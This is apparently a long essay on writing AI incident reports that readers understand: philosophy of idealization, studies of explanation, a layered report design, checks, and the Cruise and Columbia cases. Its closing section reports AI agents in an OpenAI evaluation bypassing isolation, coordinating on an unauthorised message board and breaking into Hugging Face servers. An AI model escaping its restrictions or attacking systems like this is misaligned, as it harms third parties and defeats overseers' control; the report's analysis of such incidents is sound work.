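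Understanding also requires the explanation to be right. Some creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Strevens denies that they understand how the canyon formed, even if they grasp every part of this story. He accepts that they understand it in a narrow sense, if their story at least has the form of an explanation. The feeling of understanding is separate from both, and people might have it even if their story made no sense.

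Researchers who study explanations have measured at least three things that are easy to confuse:

- **Liking:** how good or satisfying readers find the explanation.
- **Feeling:** how well readers think they understand.
- **Predicting:** whether readers can correctly say what the system would do in a case that the explanation does not describe.

Only predicting resembles the abilities on Hills's list. It is also the ability an oversight body needs most, because deciding whether to put a system back into service depends on predicting how it will behave.

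### Leaving out and falsifying

The agency could shorten its account by abstraction, leaving out true details, or by idealization, replacing them with something false:

- Abstraction: "The model flagged 30% of the claims that reached it with no date."
- Idealization: "A claim with no date has a 30% chance of a flag, whatever else it contains."

The first sentence is true, although it omits the form, the office and the calculation inside the model. The second is false, because the effect of a blank date depends on the rest of the claim. For example, a blank date raises a 1% chance of a flag to only about 9%. But anyone who uses the second sentence to estimate the work of rechecking 5,500 claims will get the right total of 1,650 flags.

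Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, makes the same distinction. She points out that every representation omits something, whereas a distortion plainly falsifies. She also describes models that are roughly right about a group but wrong about each of its members. For example, no car buyer is perfectly rational, but buyers' departures from rationality may cancel out across the market. The agency's second sentence is a falsehood of this kind.

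Elgin also argues that some falsehoods, which she calls felicitous falsehoods, help people understand things they would miss if they were given the exact truth. One of her examples is a drop of water breaking away from a tap. Physicists treat the water as a vertical line with no width and ignore gravity. Neither assumption is true, but together they show why different liquids form the same shape at the breaking point. If somebody could do the full calculation for each liquid, including its surface tension at every instant and the shape of the tap, the results would differ from liquid to liquid. Elgin thinks people would not be able to see from them that the liquids shared a pattern or that gravity had not mattered. She therefore denies that such falsehoods are only an aid for limited minds, and compares them to calculus, which nobody expects physicists to stop using.

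Strevens thinks that false assumptions work in explanations only because they mark what makes no difference. The usual explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that distant molecules exert no forces on one another. He interprets this as a claim that such forces make no difference to whether the law approximately holds. If that claim is true, as he thinks it is, the explanation is correct.

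On this reading, whether the agency's idealization is correct depends on the reader. For the manager who plans the rechecking, "whatever else it contains" means the other contents of each claim make no difference to the total, which is true as long as the mix of claims stays about the same. For a claimant who appeals, it would mean the other contents made no difference to the decision on that one claim, which is false. Strevens also says readers need something like a translation manual to get from the literal words to the true claim. Physicists learn theirs as students, but directors have nothing comparable for incident reports.

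Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, give the falsehood no credit at all. They argue that only the true parts of an idealized explanation have value for understanding, and that the false parts are merely convenient. Their main example is again a gas. A more accurate equation, the virial equation, includes the forces between the molecules:

PV / NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

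Here P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. The term with B covers interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with C covers groups of three, and so on. In a thin, hot gas the volume is large, so these terms shrink almost to zero and leave PV = NkT, the ideal gas law. The accurate derivation therefore also shows that the interactions don't matter, so pretending they don't exist only saves work.

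Sullivan and Khalifa reject one possible defense of idealization, that a vivid falsehood makes people notice what is irrelevant and that this is valuable in itself. They give a deliberately silly example, in which people can see that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only after hearing that gas particles are conscious beings who have banished Einstein. The story leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to count it as good reasoning. The products of ignorance and bias can also be very noticeable, which makes them more harmful.

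For incident reports, Sullivan and Khalifa seem to be right in most cases, because the truth is usually easy to state. The agency can write "on average, 30%" and lose nothing. Elgin's argument is stronger where nobody could use the exact truth, as with a complete list of the computations behind one answer from a language model. Any mechanistic account of such an answer will distort something, so the writer has to judge whether the distortion matters.

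It can be hard to judge whether a simplification harms an explanation. Strevens's approach assumes that the parts of a model that misrepresent can be separated from the parts that explain. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* objects that many of the best scientific models can't be divided like this, and that many idealizations distort the factors that make a difference. Incident reports can have the same fault. Suppose the furniture shop writes, "The chatbot looks for a refund rule and makes one up if it can't find any." This is easy to picture, but the whole explanation rests on a search that the chatbot may never carry out. Directors would expect the false promises to stop once the shop added the missing rule, but in this hypothetical example the chatbot still made 20 in 200 test conversations.

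A false simplification can also shift the blame. In 2021, RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health, built a model of nitrogen pollution. To reduce computation, the model treated road emissions as spreading only 5 km, while farm emissions travelled much further. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports that RIVM later removed the assumption because it had placed a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. The modellers probably saw the road limit as a technical convenience, but a farmer could have told them at once that it mattered.

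### A defence of simplified AI explanations

LIME, which fits a simple model around one decision, relies on idealization. The simple model gives each input a fixed weight, while the original may combine inputs in far more complicated ways. Critics object that LIME and similar methods produce only rationalizations, because the simple model works differently from the original and does not always reach the same decision. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best of these methods came close to 85% agreement with the original, and LIME often scored lower.

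Will Fleisher, a philosopher, accepts both facts but denies that they rule out understanding. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by using a model in which infinitely many bats reproduce asexually. These assumptions are false, but they remove the effects of chance and of mixing genes, so that the long-term benefit of returning a favour stands out. Fleisher argues that LIME does something similar. It is simple enough for people to follow, it sets the influence of unimportant inputs to zero, and it concentrates on small changes to a case, which are often the ones a person could make. He concedes that existing methods sometimes disagree and that a developer can fool some of them, but he maintains that they can provide understanding in principle.

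Sullivan replies that a method can aim at a good idealization and still fail to produce one. Following Strevens, she suggests testing an explanation by removing the inputs it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the original model still makes the same decision. In the earlier SHAP example, a claim with a blank date and a new bank account scored 50, and a claim with only the blank date scored 30. If the model flags anything above 40 and the explanation names only the blank date, replacing the new account with an old one lowers the score to 30 and removes the flag. The explanation fails the test because the new account affected the decision.

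Explanations of what would have changed the result, like those the Court of Justice favoured in the credit case, avoid part of this problem because they come from running the original model, so each can be true. But Sullivan points out that somebody still has to choose among them. In the same example, either a date or an old account would have kept the claim from being flagged. A board told only about the account might investigate new customers and do nothing about the missing dates.

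Sullivan's most useful point for incident reports is that the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it departs from the truth. Many people who receive an explanation of an AI system don't know enough about the system to do the same. Sullivan therefore wants researchers to test whether readers realise that the explanation is simplified and know what it is for. A writer who has to use an idealization can at least state its limit in the same sentence: "This figure is an average and should not be used to decide an individual appeal."

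*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes a position between Fleisher and the critics. It accepts that post-hoc explanations can give people a general grip on a model, which philosophers call objectual understanding, but denies that they show why the model produced its results. On a strict view, showing why requires an account of how the model actually works, and post-hoc explanations may describe only how it could work. After an incident, a possible mechanism can help investigators decide what to test next, but if the company bases its repair on the wrong mechanism, the system will still be faulty.

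### How well people think they understand

Psychologists have tested how accurately people judge their own understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first, 16 Yale graduate students rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, then rated their understanding again. They then answered a harder question about each of these devices, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards, and read an expert's description.

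The students lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil found the same pattern in 33 Yale undergraduates and in students elsewhere. They also found that people were much better at judging how well they knew facts, procedures and film plots, and that people overrated themselves most on devices whose working parts they could see.

These studies measured how well students felt they understood things they already knew about, not what they had learned from a report. Even so, the contrast between devices and plots suggests that directors can probably tell whether they have followed an account of events, since it is a kind of story, but are more likely to overrate their grasp of a design-level or mechanistic account. A neat diagram of the model's parts could make this worse. The studies' method also suggests asking directors to explain the failure, which reveals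 the gaps in their understanding to them as well as to the questioner. Asking "Do you understand?" only invites the inflated rating that the students gave at first.

### Irrelevant science

Technical detail can make a weak explanation look better. Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 by asking people to rate how satisfying they found explanations of psychological findings, from −3 to 3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to assume that others know what they know. Participants read either a good explanation (people find it hard to take another person's point of view) or a circular one (people make more mistakes when they judge what others know). For half of the participants, the explanation also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the argument.

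The 81 participants with no training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad, circular ones. But adding irrelevant neuroscience raised their average rating of the bad explanations from −0.73 (unsatisfying) to 0.16 (slightly satisfying), while hardly changing their ratings of the good ones. Weisberg and colleagues then tested 22 students on an introductory cognitive neuroscience course, who were as impressed by the added neuroscience as the novices, even at the end of the course. Among 48 experts, it did not improve ratings of the bad explanations and lowered ratings of the good ones.

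In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor tested whether irrelevant detail makes explanations more appealing only when it is about the brain. They wrote good and bad explanations for findings in social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. To some they added irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological finding. In several of the fields, readers preferred the explanations with the added information. So people seem to be drawn to descriptions of smaller parts and more basic processes in general.

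That description fits a mechanistic account of an AI failure rather well. In the furniture shop example, an investigator might write "The chatbot promised refunds because it tends to promise refunds" or "The chatbot promised refunds because activity in its middle layers led it to promise refunds." Neither sentence explains the promises, but directors might well rate the second higher. Participants in these experiments didn't have to predict anything, so the results don't show that irrelevant detail leads to worse decisions.

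### A taste for concrete detail

If readers agreed with Strevens, they would prefer an explanation without details that made no difference to the outcome. In 2017, Christos Bechlivanidis, David Lagnado and colleagues tested this in several experiments by asking people to rate explanations of ordinary events. Some explanations named only the general property that caused the event, while others gave the particulars.

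People preferred explanations with specific details, and often rated an explanation lower for omitting an accurate detail that had no bearing on the outcome. They did care about causes, because they gave lower ratings to concrete explanations that failed to convey the property that mattered. A board might therefore prefer "The update of 2 June removed the dates from the claims received at the Northgate office" to "The claims had no date", provided the directors could still see that the missing dates were the problem.

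The philosophers were describing what makes an explanation good, not what people enjoy, so this result does not refute them. The preference for detail may also be reasonable, because dates and places can suggest that the writer has looked into the matter, and they give a suspicious reader something to check. A writer can include a few details that an auditor could verify and state the general cause separately, so that readers don't mistake a detail such as the Northgate office for part of the cause.

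Research on AI systems has produced a similar result. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), people compared explanations of moves by an agent playing the video game Frogger. When the agent failed, they generally preferred the detailed explanations, even when these were harder to read or contained grammatical errors. One participant liked being able to "understand the full reasoning behind the movements". Others preferred the short version because they found it easier to look for a mistake one step at a time. The detailed explanations may have improved understanding, but these are again reports of what people liked and felt, which cannot show whether they did.

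### Testing what readers can do

Todd Kulesza and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding in 2013. They gave 17 people a system that recommended music and explained its choices. The explanations varied in completeness (how much of the system they covered) and soundness (how accurately they described what they covered). Less complete explanations use more abstraction, and less sound ones use more idealization. They then asked the participants questions about how the recommender worked and scored the answers.

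The people who received the most complete and accurate explanations understood the system best. Completeness seemed to matter more than accuracy, and people who received more complete explanations were also more likely to think they were worth the effort. When the explanations were very inaccurate, people found them more tiring and lost trust in them.

The study's shorter explanations left out information that affected the recommendations, such as some of the data the system used. No philosopher in the debate recommends leaving out such information, so the result conflicts less with the advice to omit detail than it first appears to. The study is evidence against cutting relevant causes, but it provides little evidence about whether cutting irrelevant ones does harm. It was also very small, with only four or five people for each version, and a bad song recommendation does less harm than a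 wrongful fraud investigation.

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people looked at apartments in New York and a model's estimates of their prices. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw exactly how it weighted these facts, and others saw only its estimates. Participants first guessed what the model would say, then saw its answer and gave their own estimate of the price.

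People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing its estimates, but they did not follow its good advice any more closely than other participants. When an apartment was unusual, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model made a large error, and people who could see its workings were worse at correcting for it. The researchers suspected information overload. In a later experiment, pointing out that an apartment was unusual helped people notice the problem.

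Predicting a system's output and spotting its mistakes are separate skills. A director could learn from an incident report exactly how a fraud model weighs a missing date and still not ask whether it should weigh missing dates at all, because knowing the rule can make its results look reasonable. The writer therefore has a reason to describe the cases where the model goes wrong before explaining how it works, and to state what a correct answer would have been.

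### Judges, doctors and data scientists

Unlike most participants in these experiments, people who read incident reports can take days over a document and ask a specialist to explain it. They also have more at stake. Weisberg's results for experts suggest that the right training protects people from irrelevant detail, but the results for students suggest that one course may not be enough. Three studies of professionals give better evidence of how expertise affects readers.

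In 2012, Lisa Aspinwall and colleagues asked 181 US state court judges to sentence an imaginary offender diagnosed with psychopathy. All the judges read about the diagnosis, and some also read expert testimony about a biological mechanism behind it. Those who read the testimony gave an average sentence of 12.83 years, compared with 13.93 years for those who did not. The testimony was relevant, since a judge may think that a biological cause makes an offender less responsible, so the shorter sentences were not necessarily a mistake. But the result shows that describing a mechanism can change an experienced decision-maker's view of blame, even when the conduct is the same. A company that explains a failure through "features" and "circuits" might get similar leniency from a regulator, whether or not it deserves it.

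Expertise in the technology does not solve the problem either. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use tools that explain AI models and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed, though they were much more familiar with the subject than any board. If a company's analysts read too much into a SHAP chart, they will pass the mistake on to the directors in simpler words, and the directors will have no way to detect it.

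Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians in 2023. The clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays, sometimes with help from an AI model. Some also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model's advice. Their accuracy was 73% without the AI, and the table shows how much each kind of help changed it.

| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
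|---|---|
| Ordinary model, advice only | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, advice and explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, advice only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, advice and explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations should have helped the clinicians see that the biased model was relying on the wrong parts of the image, but the small improvement, from −11.3 to −9.1, could have been due to chance. The clinicians were experts in medicine but not in how such models fail, and they were completing an online survey instead of discussing a patient with colleagues. These two limits affect the comparison with boards in opposite directions, because directors know even less about the models but have colleagues to discuss them with.

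### What may carry over to a board

None of these experiments had directors, auditors or AI regulators read an incident report. The AI studies date from 2013 to 2023 and used music recommenders, price models and X-ray classifiers, not language models acting as agents. Some of the results still seem more likely than others to apply to a board.

| Result | What the researchers measured | Who took part | Would it apply to a board with time and advisers? |
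|---|---|---|---|
| People overrate their grasp of how things work | Feeling | Students | Probably. More time does not expose the gap unless somebody asks for an explanation |
| Irrelevant lower-level science makes weak explanations more attractive | Liking | Novices, students and experts | Probably for directors reading alone, less so if an independent expert reads the report first |
| People prefer concrete particulars | Liking | Members of the public | Uncertain. Directors may want particulars for good reasons |
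| Fuller and more accurate explanations improve people's picture of a system | Answers about how the system works | 17 users of a music recommender | Plausible, but the evidence is thin |
| Seeing a model's workings makes its errors harder to correct | Predicting and correcting | Online volunteers | Uncertain. An adviser could catch the error, but a long report adds to the overload |
| Explanations do little to protect people from a biased model | Correct decisions | Clinicians | Probably, unless an adviser knows how such models fail |

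Advisers help a board only if they see detail that the board does not. An adviser who receives the same three-sentence summary as the directors can check whether the argument is consistent, but not whether the evidence supports it. An adviser briefed by the company's engineers may just repeat the engineers' confidence. The Financial Stability Institute's warning that explanation techniques can be unstable or misleading applies especially to this second case. The detail that a writer cuts from the main text should therefore go to someone who has time to test it and is independent of the team that wrote the report.

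More reading time also helps only up to a point. Directors with a week to read might catch a circular explanation that an online volunteer with two minutes would accept. But a longer reading period often comes with a longer document, and irrelevant feature names distract from the sentence about where the system still fails. If the agency has room for one more fact in its board paper, "Next month, the model will still flag 30% of any claims that arrive without a date" would be a better choice than the figure of 2.33. Directors may like it less and feel that they understand less, but they would be able to predict the next incident. The agency can check whether they do by trying the page on one director before the meeting.

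## Assembling the report and checking what was left out

A page that a director understands may be useless to an auditor, who needs the figure of 2.33 and the reruns behind it. The benefits agency can serve both with a single report in four layers. Directors can stop after the first page, and anyone who doubts a sentence there can trace it to the records.

### Four layers

| Layer | What the agency puts there | Main readers |
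|---|---|---|
| Decision page | What happened, what the reader has to decide, the proposed repair, and where the model still fails | Directors, senior regulators |
| Pattern and cause | The flag rates with and without a date, how the update removed the dates, and why nobody noticed | Managers, regulators' case officers |
| Evidence | The reruns, the comparison groups, and the explanations that investigators ruled out | Auditors, independent advisers |
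| Technical annex | The model version, the 2.33 figure, the test scripts and the logs | Specialists |

Each statement on the decision page is followed by the number of the paragraph that supports it. For example, the page might say, "The fault led to 1,430 extra flags (paragraph 2.4)." Paragraph 2.4 subtracts the 220 undated claims that the model would have flagged anyway from the 1,650 that it did flag. It also refers to the rerun in the evidence layer that produced the 220, and the annex lists every claim with its score before and after the agency restored the date.

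The layers are easier to write from the bottom up. A writer who starts with the decision page will be tempted to look for evidence that fits it, and may not find any. If no passage supports a claim on that page, the writer has to remove it.

The agency should also state on the page when its findings will stop applying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The agency could write, "These findings apply to the current model and the June intake software." If someone retrains the model in September, directors will know they can't rely on the 30% figure.

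### Confidence, open questions and redactions

Doubts tend to disappear as a report gets shorter. An investigator writes "probably", a manager cuts the word to shorten the sentence, and the board reads the claim as fact. The table uses invented sentences to show how the agency could keep its doubts visible in every layer.

| Layer | Confidence | Open question | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision page | "We are confident that missing dates caused the extra flags." | "We do not know why the model reacts to a missing date, so the fault could return." | "We have removed nothing that affects this decision." |
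| Pattern and cause | "High confidence: the rate returned to 4% when we restored the dates." | "Either the model learned this from past cases, or the software turns blanks into 1970." | "We have left out the score that triggers a flag, because fraudsters could use it." |
| Evidence | "Three reruns, covering 10,500 claims." | "We have not yet tested claims with a truly empty date field." | "We have replaced names and bank details with codes." |
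| Technical annex | The result of every run, including failed ones | The script for the missing test, and who will run it | "The regulator holds a complete copy." |

Readers need to be able to tell whether a gap in the report means that nobody knows the answer, that the agency couldn't get the evidence, or that the agency is withholding it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to ask the provider for missing evidence, and to record the gap in their report if they still can't get it. If the model's developer refused to share its training data, for example, the agency should name the developer and the data.

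### The decision check

A report can have all four layers and still mislead, because the most important fact may be in the annex. Three checks can catch this, though their pass marks are untested rules of thumb.

The decision check looks for omitted facts that would change what the reader does:

1. Write down the decision and every option open to the reader, including asking for more evidence.
2. Have someone who did not draft the decision page list the facts in the lower layers that it leaves out.
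3. Ask two people separately, for each fact, whether a reasonable reader might choose differently after learning it.

The page passes if both people answer no every time, and any fact that gets a yes from either of them is added to it. At the agency, the test scripts can stay in the annex, but the page needs to include the fact that the model will still flag 30% of any undated claims, because a board that knew this might pay for a permanent repair.

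The company's internal debates are a good guide to what the report should include. If engineers debated switching a system off because of some fact, a regulator would probably want to consider that fact too.

### The prediction check

The prediction check asks someone who has read only the decision page what the system would do in eight new cases. For each case, the reader can answer that the system would behave normally, that it would fail, or that the page does not settle the question. The agency's cases might include these:

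- Paper claims that have a date. The model flags them at the normal rate.
- Online claims that applicants sent without a date after the repair. The model flags far too many.
- Claims dated 1 January 1900. The page does not settle this, because nobody has tested that date.

Wherever possible, investigators should get the correct answers by running the system, since the writer may share the reader's mistake.

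The page passes if the reader gets at least six of the eight right, which someone guessing at random would manage about 2% of the time. Whatever the score, the page fails if the reader expects normal behaviour in a case where the system fails or where its behaviour is unknown. After rewriting the page, the agency needs a new reader, because the old one has seen the answers.

### The tracing check

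For the tracing check, a reviewer who took no part in the investigation traces every figure and causal claim on the decision page down to a record. At each step, the reviewer notes whether the cited passage exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim has lost a qualifier such as "probably". The reviewer then picks the three most serious doubts in the evidence layer and checks whether they appear on the decision page.

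The report passes if every claim can be traced to a record that supports it as strongly as it is worded, and if each of the three doubts either appears in the report or has already passed the decision check. Even one claim without such a record fails the report, because readers can't tell which claims are sound.

### Cruise and the video

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. Smart Cities Dive reports that, according to a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, the car hit her at 18.6 mph and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and its sensors had not properly detected where she was. The car had also wrongly labelled the event as a side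 collision, according to Fortune (2024).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with another state regulator (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees had learned about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video at the briefings and wait for questions. The video had no sound and showed the dragging in one of nine panes, and a poor internet connection probably disrupted it in three of the meetings. Nobody from Cruise explained the dragging to the DMV or to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

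The briefings would have failed the decision check. The regulators had to decide whether Cruise's cars could stay on the road, and a company lawyer had called the car's movement the "Biggest issue candidly" while preparing for the NHTSA meeting. That afternoon, Cruise's leaders discussed grounding the fleet until engineers had improved the cars' ability to detect people underneath them or outside the area immediately around them. They decided against it, but the discussion shows that the car's movement was relevant to the regulators' decision.

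They would also have failed the prediction check. Someone at the NHTSA meeting remarked that moving was the last thing you would want to do with a pedestrian underneath. Witnesses disagree about who said it first, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. An official who relied on the briefing would probably have expected a Cruise car to stay still in such a case.

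The tracing check would have caught a mistake in Cruise's written reports. Its first report to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although the form called for details of what happened after the crash. The second, a week later, stated that there were no updates, although Cruise's engineers had charted the car's movements on the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that a paralegal had asked colleagues for news of the incident, and of the pedestrian in particular. One replied, "Unfortunately no", but was referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition. An outsider who traced "no updates" to its source would have found this reply and seen that it did not support the claim.

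Cruise did send NHTSA the complete video within three hours of the meeting, and officials discovered the dragging by watching it. Quinn Emanuel considered this hard to reconcile with a plan to hide anything, and concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead. But the video supplied only the evidence part of a layered report, and did not make up for the missing explanation, which belonged on the decision page.

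In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission seems to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, although the firm had called its findings provisional.

### Columbia and the slide

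When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came loose and hit its left wing. Boeing engineers quickly assessed the damage for NASA. In an account quoted in *Professional Issues Assessment 3* (Wadler, 2013), Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, describes the three reports Boeing prepared, which had 28 slides in total. The doubts were often in the lower-level bullet points, away from the highlighted summaries. NASA officials concluded from the reports that Columbia was not in danger and did not investigate the damage further. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

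The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the slides along with Tufte's criticism of it. The slide's title was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could easily have read this as good news about the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat, but "conservatism" referred to the choice of models for predicting damage. The most important fact was in the last line. The engineers estimated the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the size of the 3-cubic-inch pieces that the test data came from. (Later analysis put the difference at 400 times.) Tufte suggested a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

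| Check | Result for the slide |
|---|---|
| Decision | Fails. NASA had to decide whether to look for damage, and a manager who knew that the tests did not cover foam of this size would have had a reason to look |
| Prediction | Fails. Asked what such a large piece would do, a reader of the title would expect less damage than the model predicted, but the tests could not settle the question |
| Tracing | Fails. The title leads down to tests on tiny pieces, and the main doubt never reaches the title |

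The decision check works only if the writer lists the options honestly, including the option of asking for more evidence. NASA managers told the board that "we couldn't have done anything about it anyway". If the writer had accepted this, no fact about the foam could have changed the decision, and the slide would have passed the check. But engineers had asked for images of the shuttle, and managers had refused.

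Someone also has to repeat the checks on the last and shortest version, because each cut may look harmless to the person who makes it. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes even after cuts, and the managers who ran the mission then received it as a three-minute item. The board observed that information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy, and that weak signals can vanish.

A better slide might not have saved the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also blamed managers who had already made up their minds, and found that engineers' worried e-mails never reached the people in charge. But a clear title would have made the danger harder to dismiss in three minutes.

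### Reasons for withholding detail

Companies often leave out some or all of the cause of an incident. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security counted 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. Only 24% of the disclosures gave the full root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days. Manifold sells AI security products and decided for itself what counted as full disclosure. Its figures cover only what companies made public, and regulators may have received more.

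Companies can have good reasons for withholding detail, but each reason covers less than they may claim.

**Trade secrets** are mostly a problem for the annex. Cruise removed confidential business information from Exponent's analysis before publishing it, but the published version still included the car's speed and how far it dragged the pedestrian. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving boards, and in some cases regulators, the full version of an audit report and publishing a redacted one. A few reviewers could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. An AI summary could leave out the crucial fact as easily as one written by a person, so it would need the same three checks.

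Security is a good reason to delay some details. If a company explains how its agent escaped from a test environment before it has repaired the weakness, someone may use the explanation to repeat the escape. But the company can still give the regulator the full account at once and publish it after the repair. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told IT Brew that the established system for disclosing software flaws is a reasonable model. He would often warn a product's users before telling the public.

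**Legal exposure** is harder to deal with, because people who sue the company may quote its explanation in court. Its lawyers may prefer to keep an investigation under legal privilege, which protects confidential advice. The company can put that advice in a separate document and leave the facts and causes in the report. It should also consider the legal risk of saying too little, since Cruise's criminal fine was for leaving information out.

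Privacy can justify withholding a name or a picture, but rarely the event itself. People Quinn Emanuel interviewed said Cruise's chief executive wanted to show the media only four seconds of video, to avoid showing the pedestrian's injuries. Cruise could have kept the images private and still told reporters in one sentence that the car had dragged her. Instead, hours after its leaders knew otherwise, it was still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately.

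The writer should mark each redaction and state what kind of information is missing, why it was removed, and who has seen it. Readers also need to know whether the missing information would change the report's conclusion. They have little reason to take the company's word for this, but an independent reviewer who has seen the full version can tell them.

But a reviewer's independence has limits too. Quinn Emanuel had unrestricted access to Cruise's staff and files, interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. But it interviewed none of the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) points out that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. GM had urged Cruise to include the dragging in its third report to NHTSA, so GM's discussions might have shown what the parent company knew and when. An incident report should therefore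 state who paid the reviewer and what the reviewer did not examine.

### Abstraction errors and assurance levels

A reviewer can confirm every sentence in a report and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that a partial or simplified object of study is treated as enough to judge the whole. Leaving out detail becomes an abstraction error when the reader draws a conclusion the remaining detail can't support.

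They describe four ways in which this can happen. The examples from the furniture shop are invented.

- **Portfolio blindness:** auditors examine the best-known system and miss a riskier one. The shop repairs its public chatbot, but its telephone agent uses the same model and still promises refunds.
- **Configuration drift:** the system changes after the test. The chatbot passes, and a week later someone edits its system prompt.
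- **Safe parts, unsafe whole:** each component works alone but not in combination. The chatbot only drafts promises and the payment tool only follows instructions, but together they pay out refunds that nobody approved.
- **Boundary mismatch:** auditors check the well-protected public service and overlook weaker protection behind it. Customers can't alter the chatbot, but any employee can edit the policy text it relies on.

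Cruise's first report to NHTSA contained a similar error. Some employees thought the form covered only the collision, so they left out what the car did next.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust an audit. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
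| AAL-1 | Spend a few weeks testing one system from outside, with a limited set of internal documents | Intentional concealment, and gaps between policy and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spend months on internal records and interviews, repeat some of the company's tests, and check that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
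| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with access to all its models and training data | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable straight away. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but the table openly states what even an expensive audit would miss.

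The levels apply to audits of a company's safety and security, so a reviewer who has examined only one incident should not claim to have reached a level. The descriptions of access and blind spots are still useful. "An independent firm has reviewed this report" could mean three weeks of reading or two years of monitoring. A regulator who suspects that a company is hiding something would learn more from this invented statement: "The reviewers spent three weeks on the incident. They reran our tests but did not see the training data, and they would probably not have detected deliberate concealment."

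## One incident in four published accounts

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, began in an internal evaluation at OpenAI. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software, and had deliberately left out many of its products' safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran without the usual protections on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers can use.

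OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they bypassed both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, mostly between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

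The victim, the developer and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts of these events. A regulator who read only one account might order different repairs depending on which one it was.

### Four accounts and their readers

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and later published a forensic timeline. Dubach puts the number of recovered agent actions at about 17,600. The timeline is an event account, and because it comes from the victim, it is the natural place to find out which systems the agents reached. But Hugging Face's records can't show what task OpenAI had set the agents or how it had trained them.

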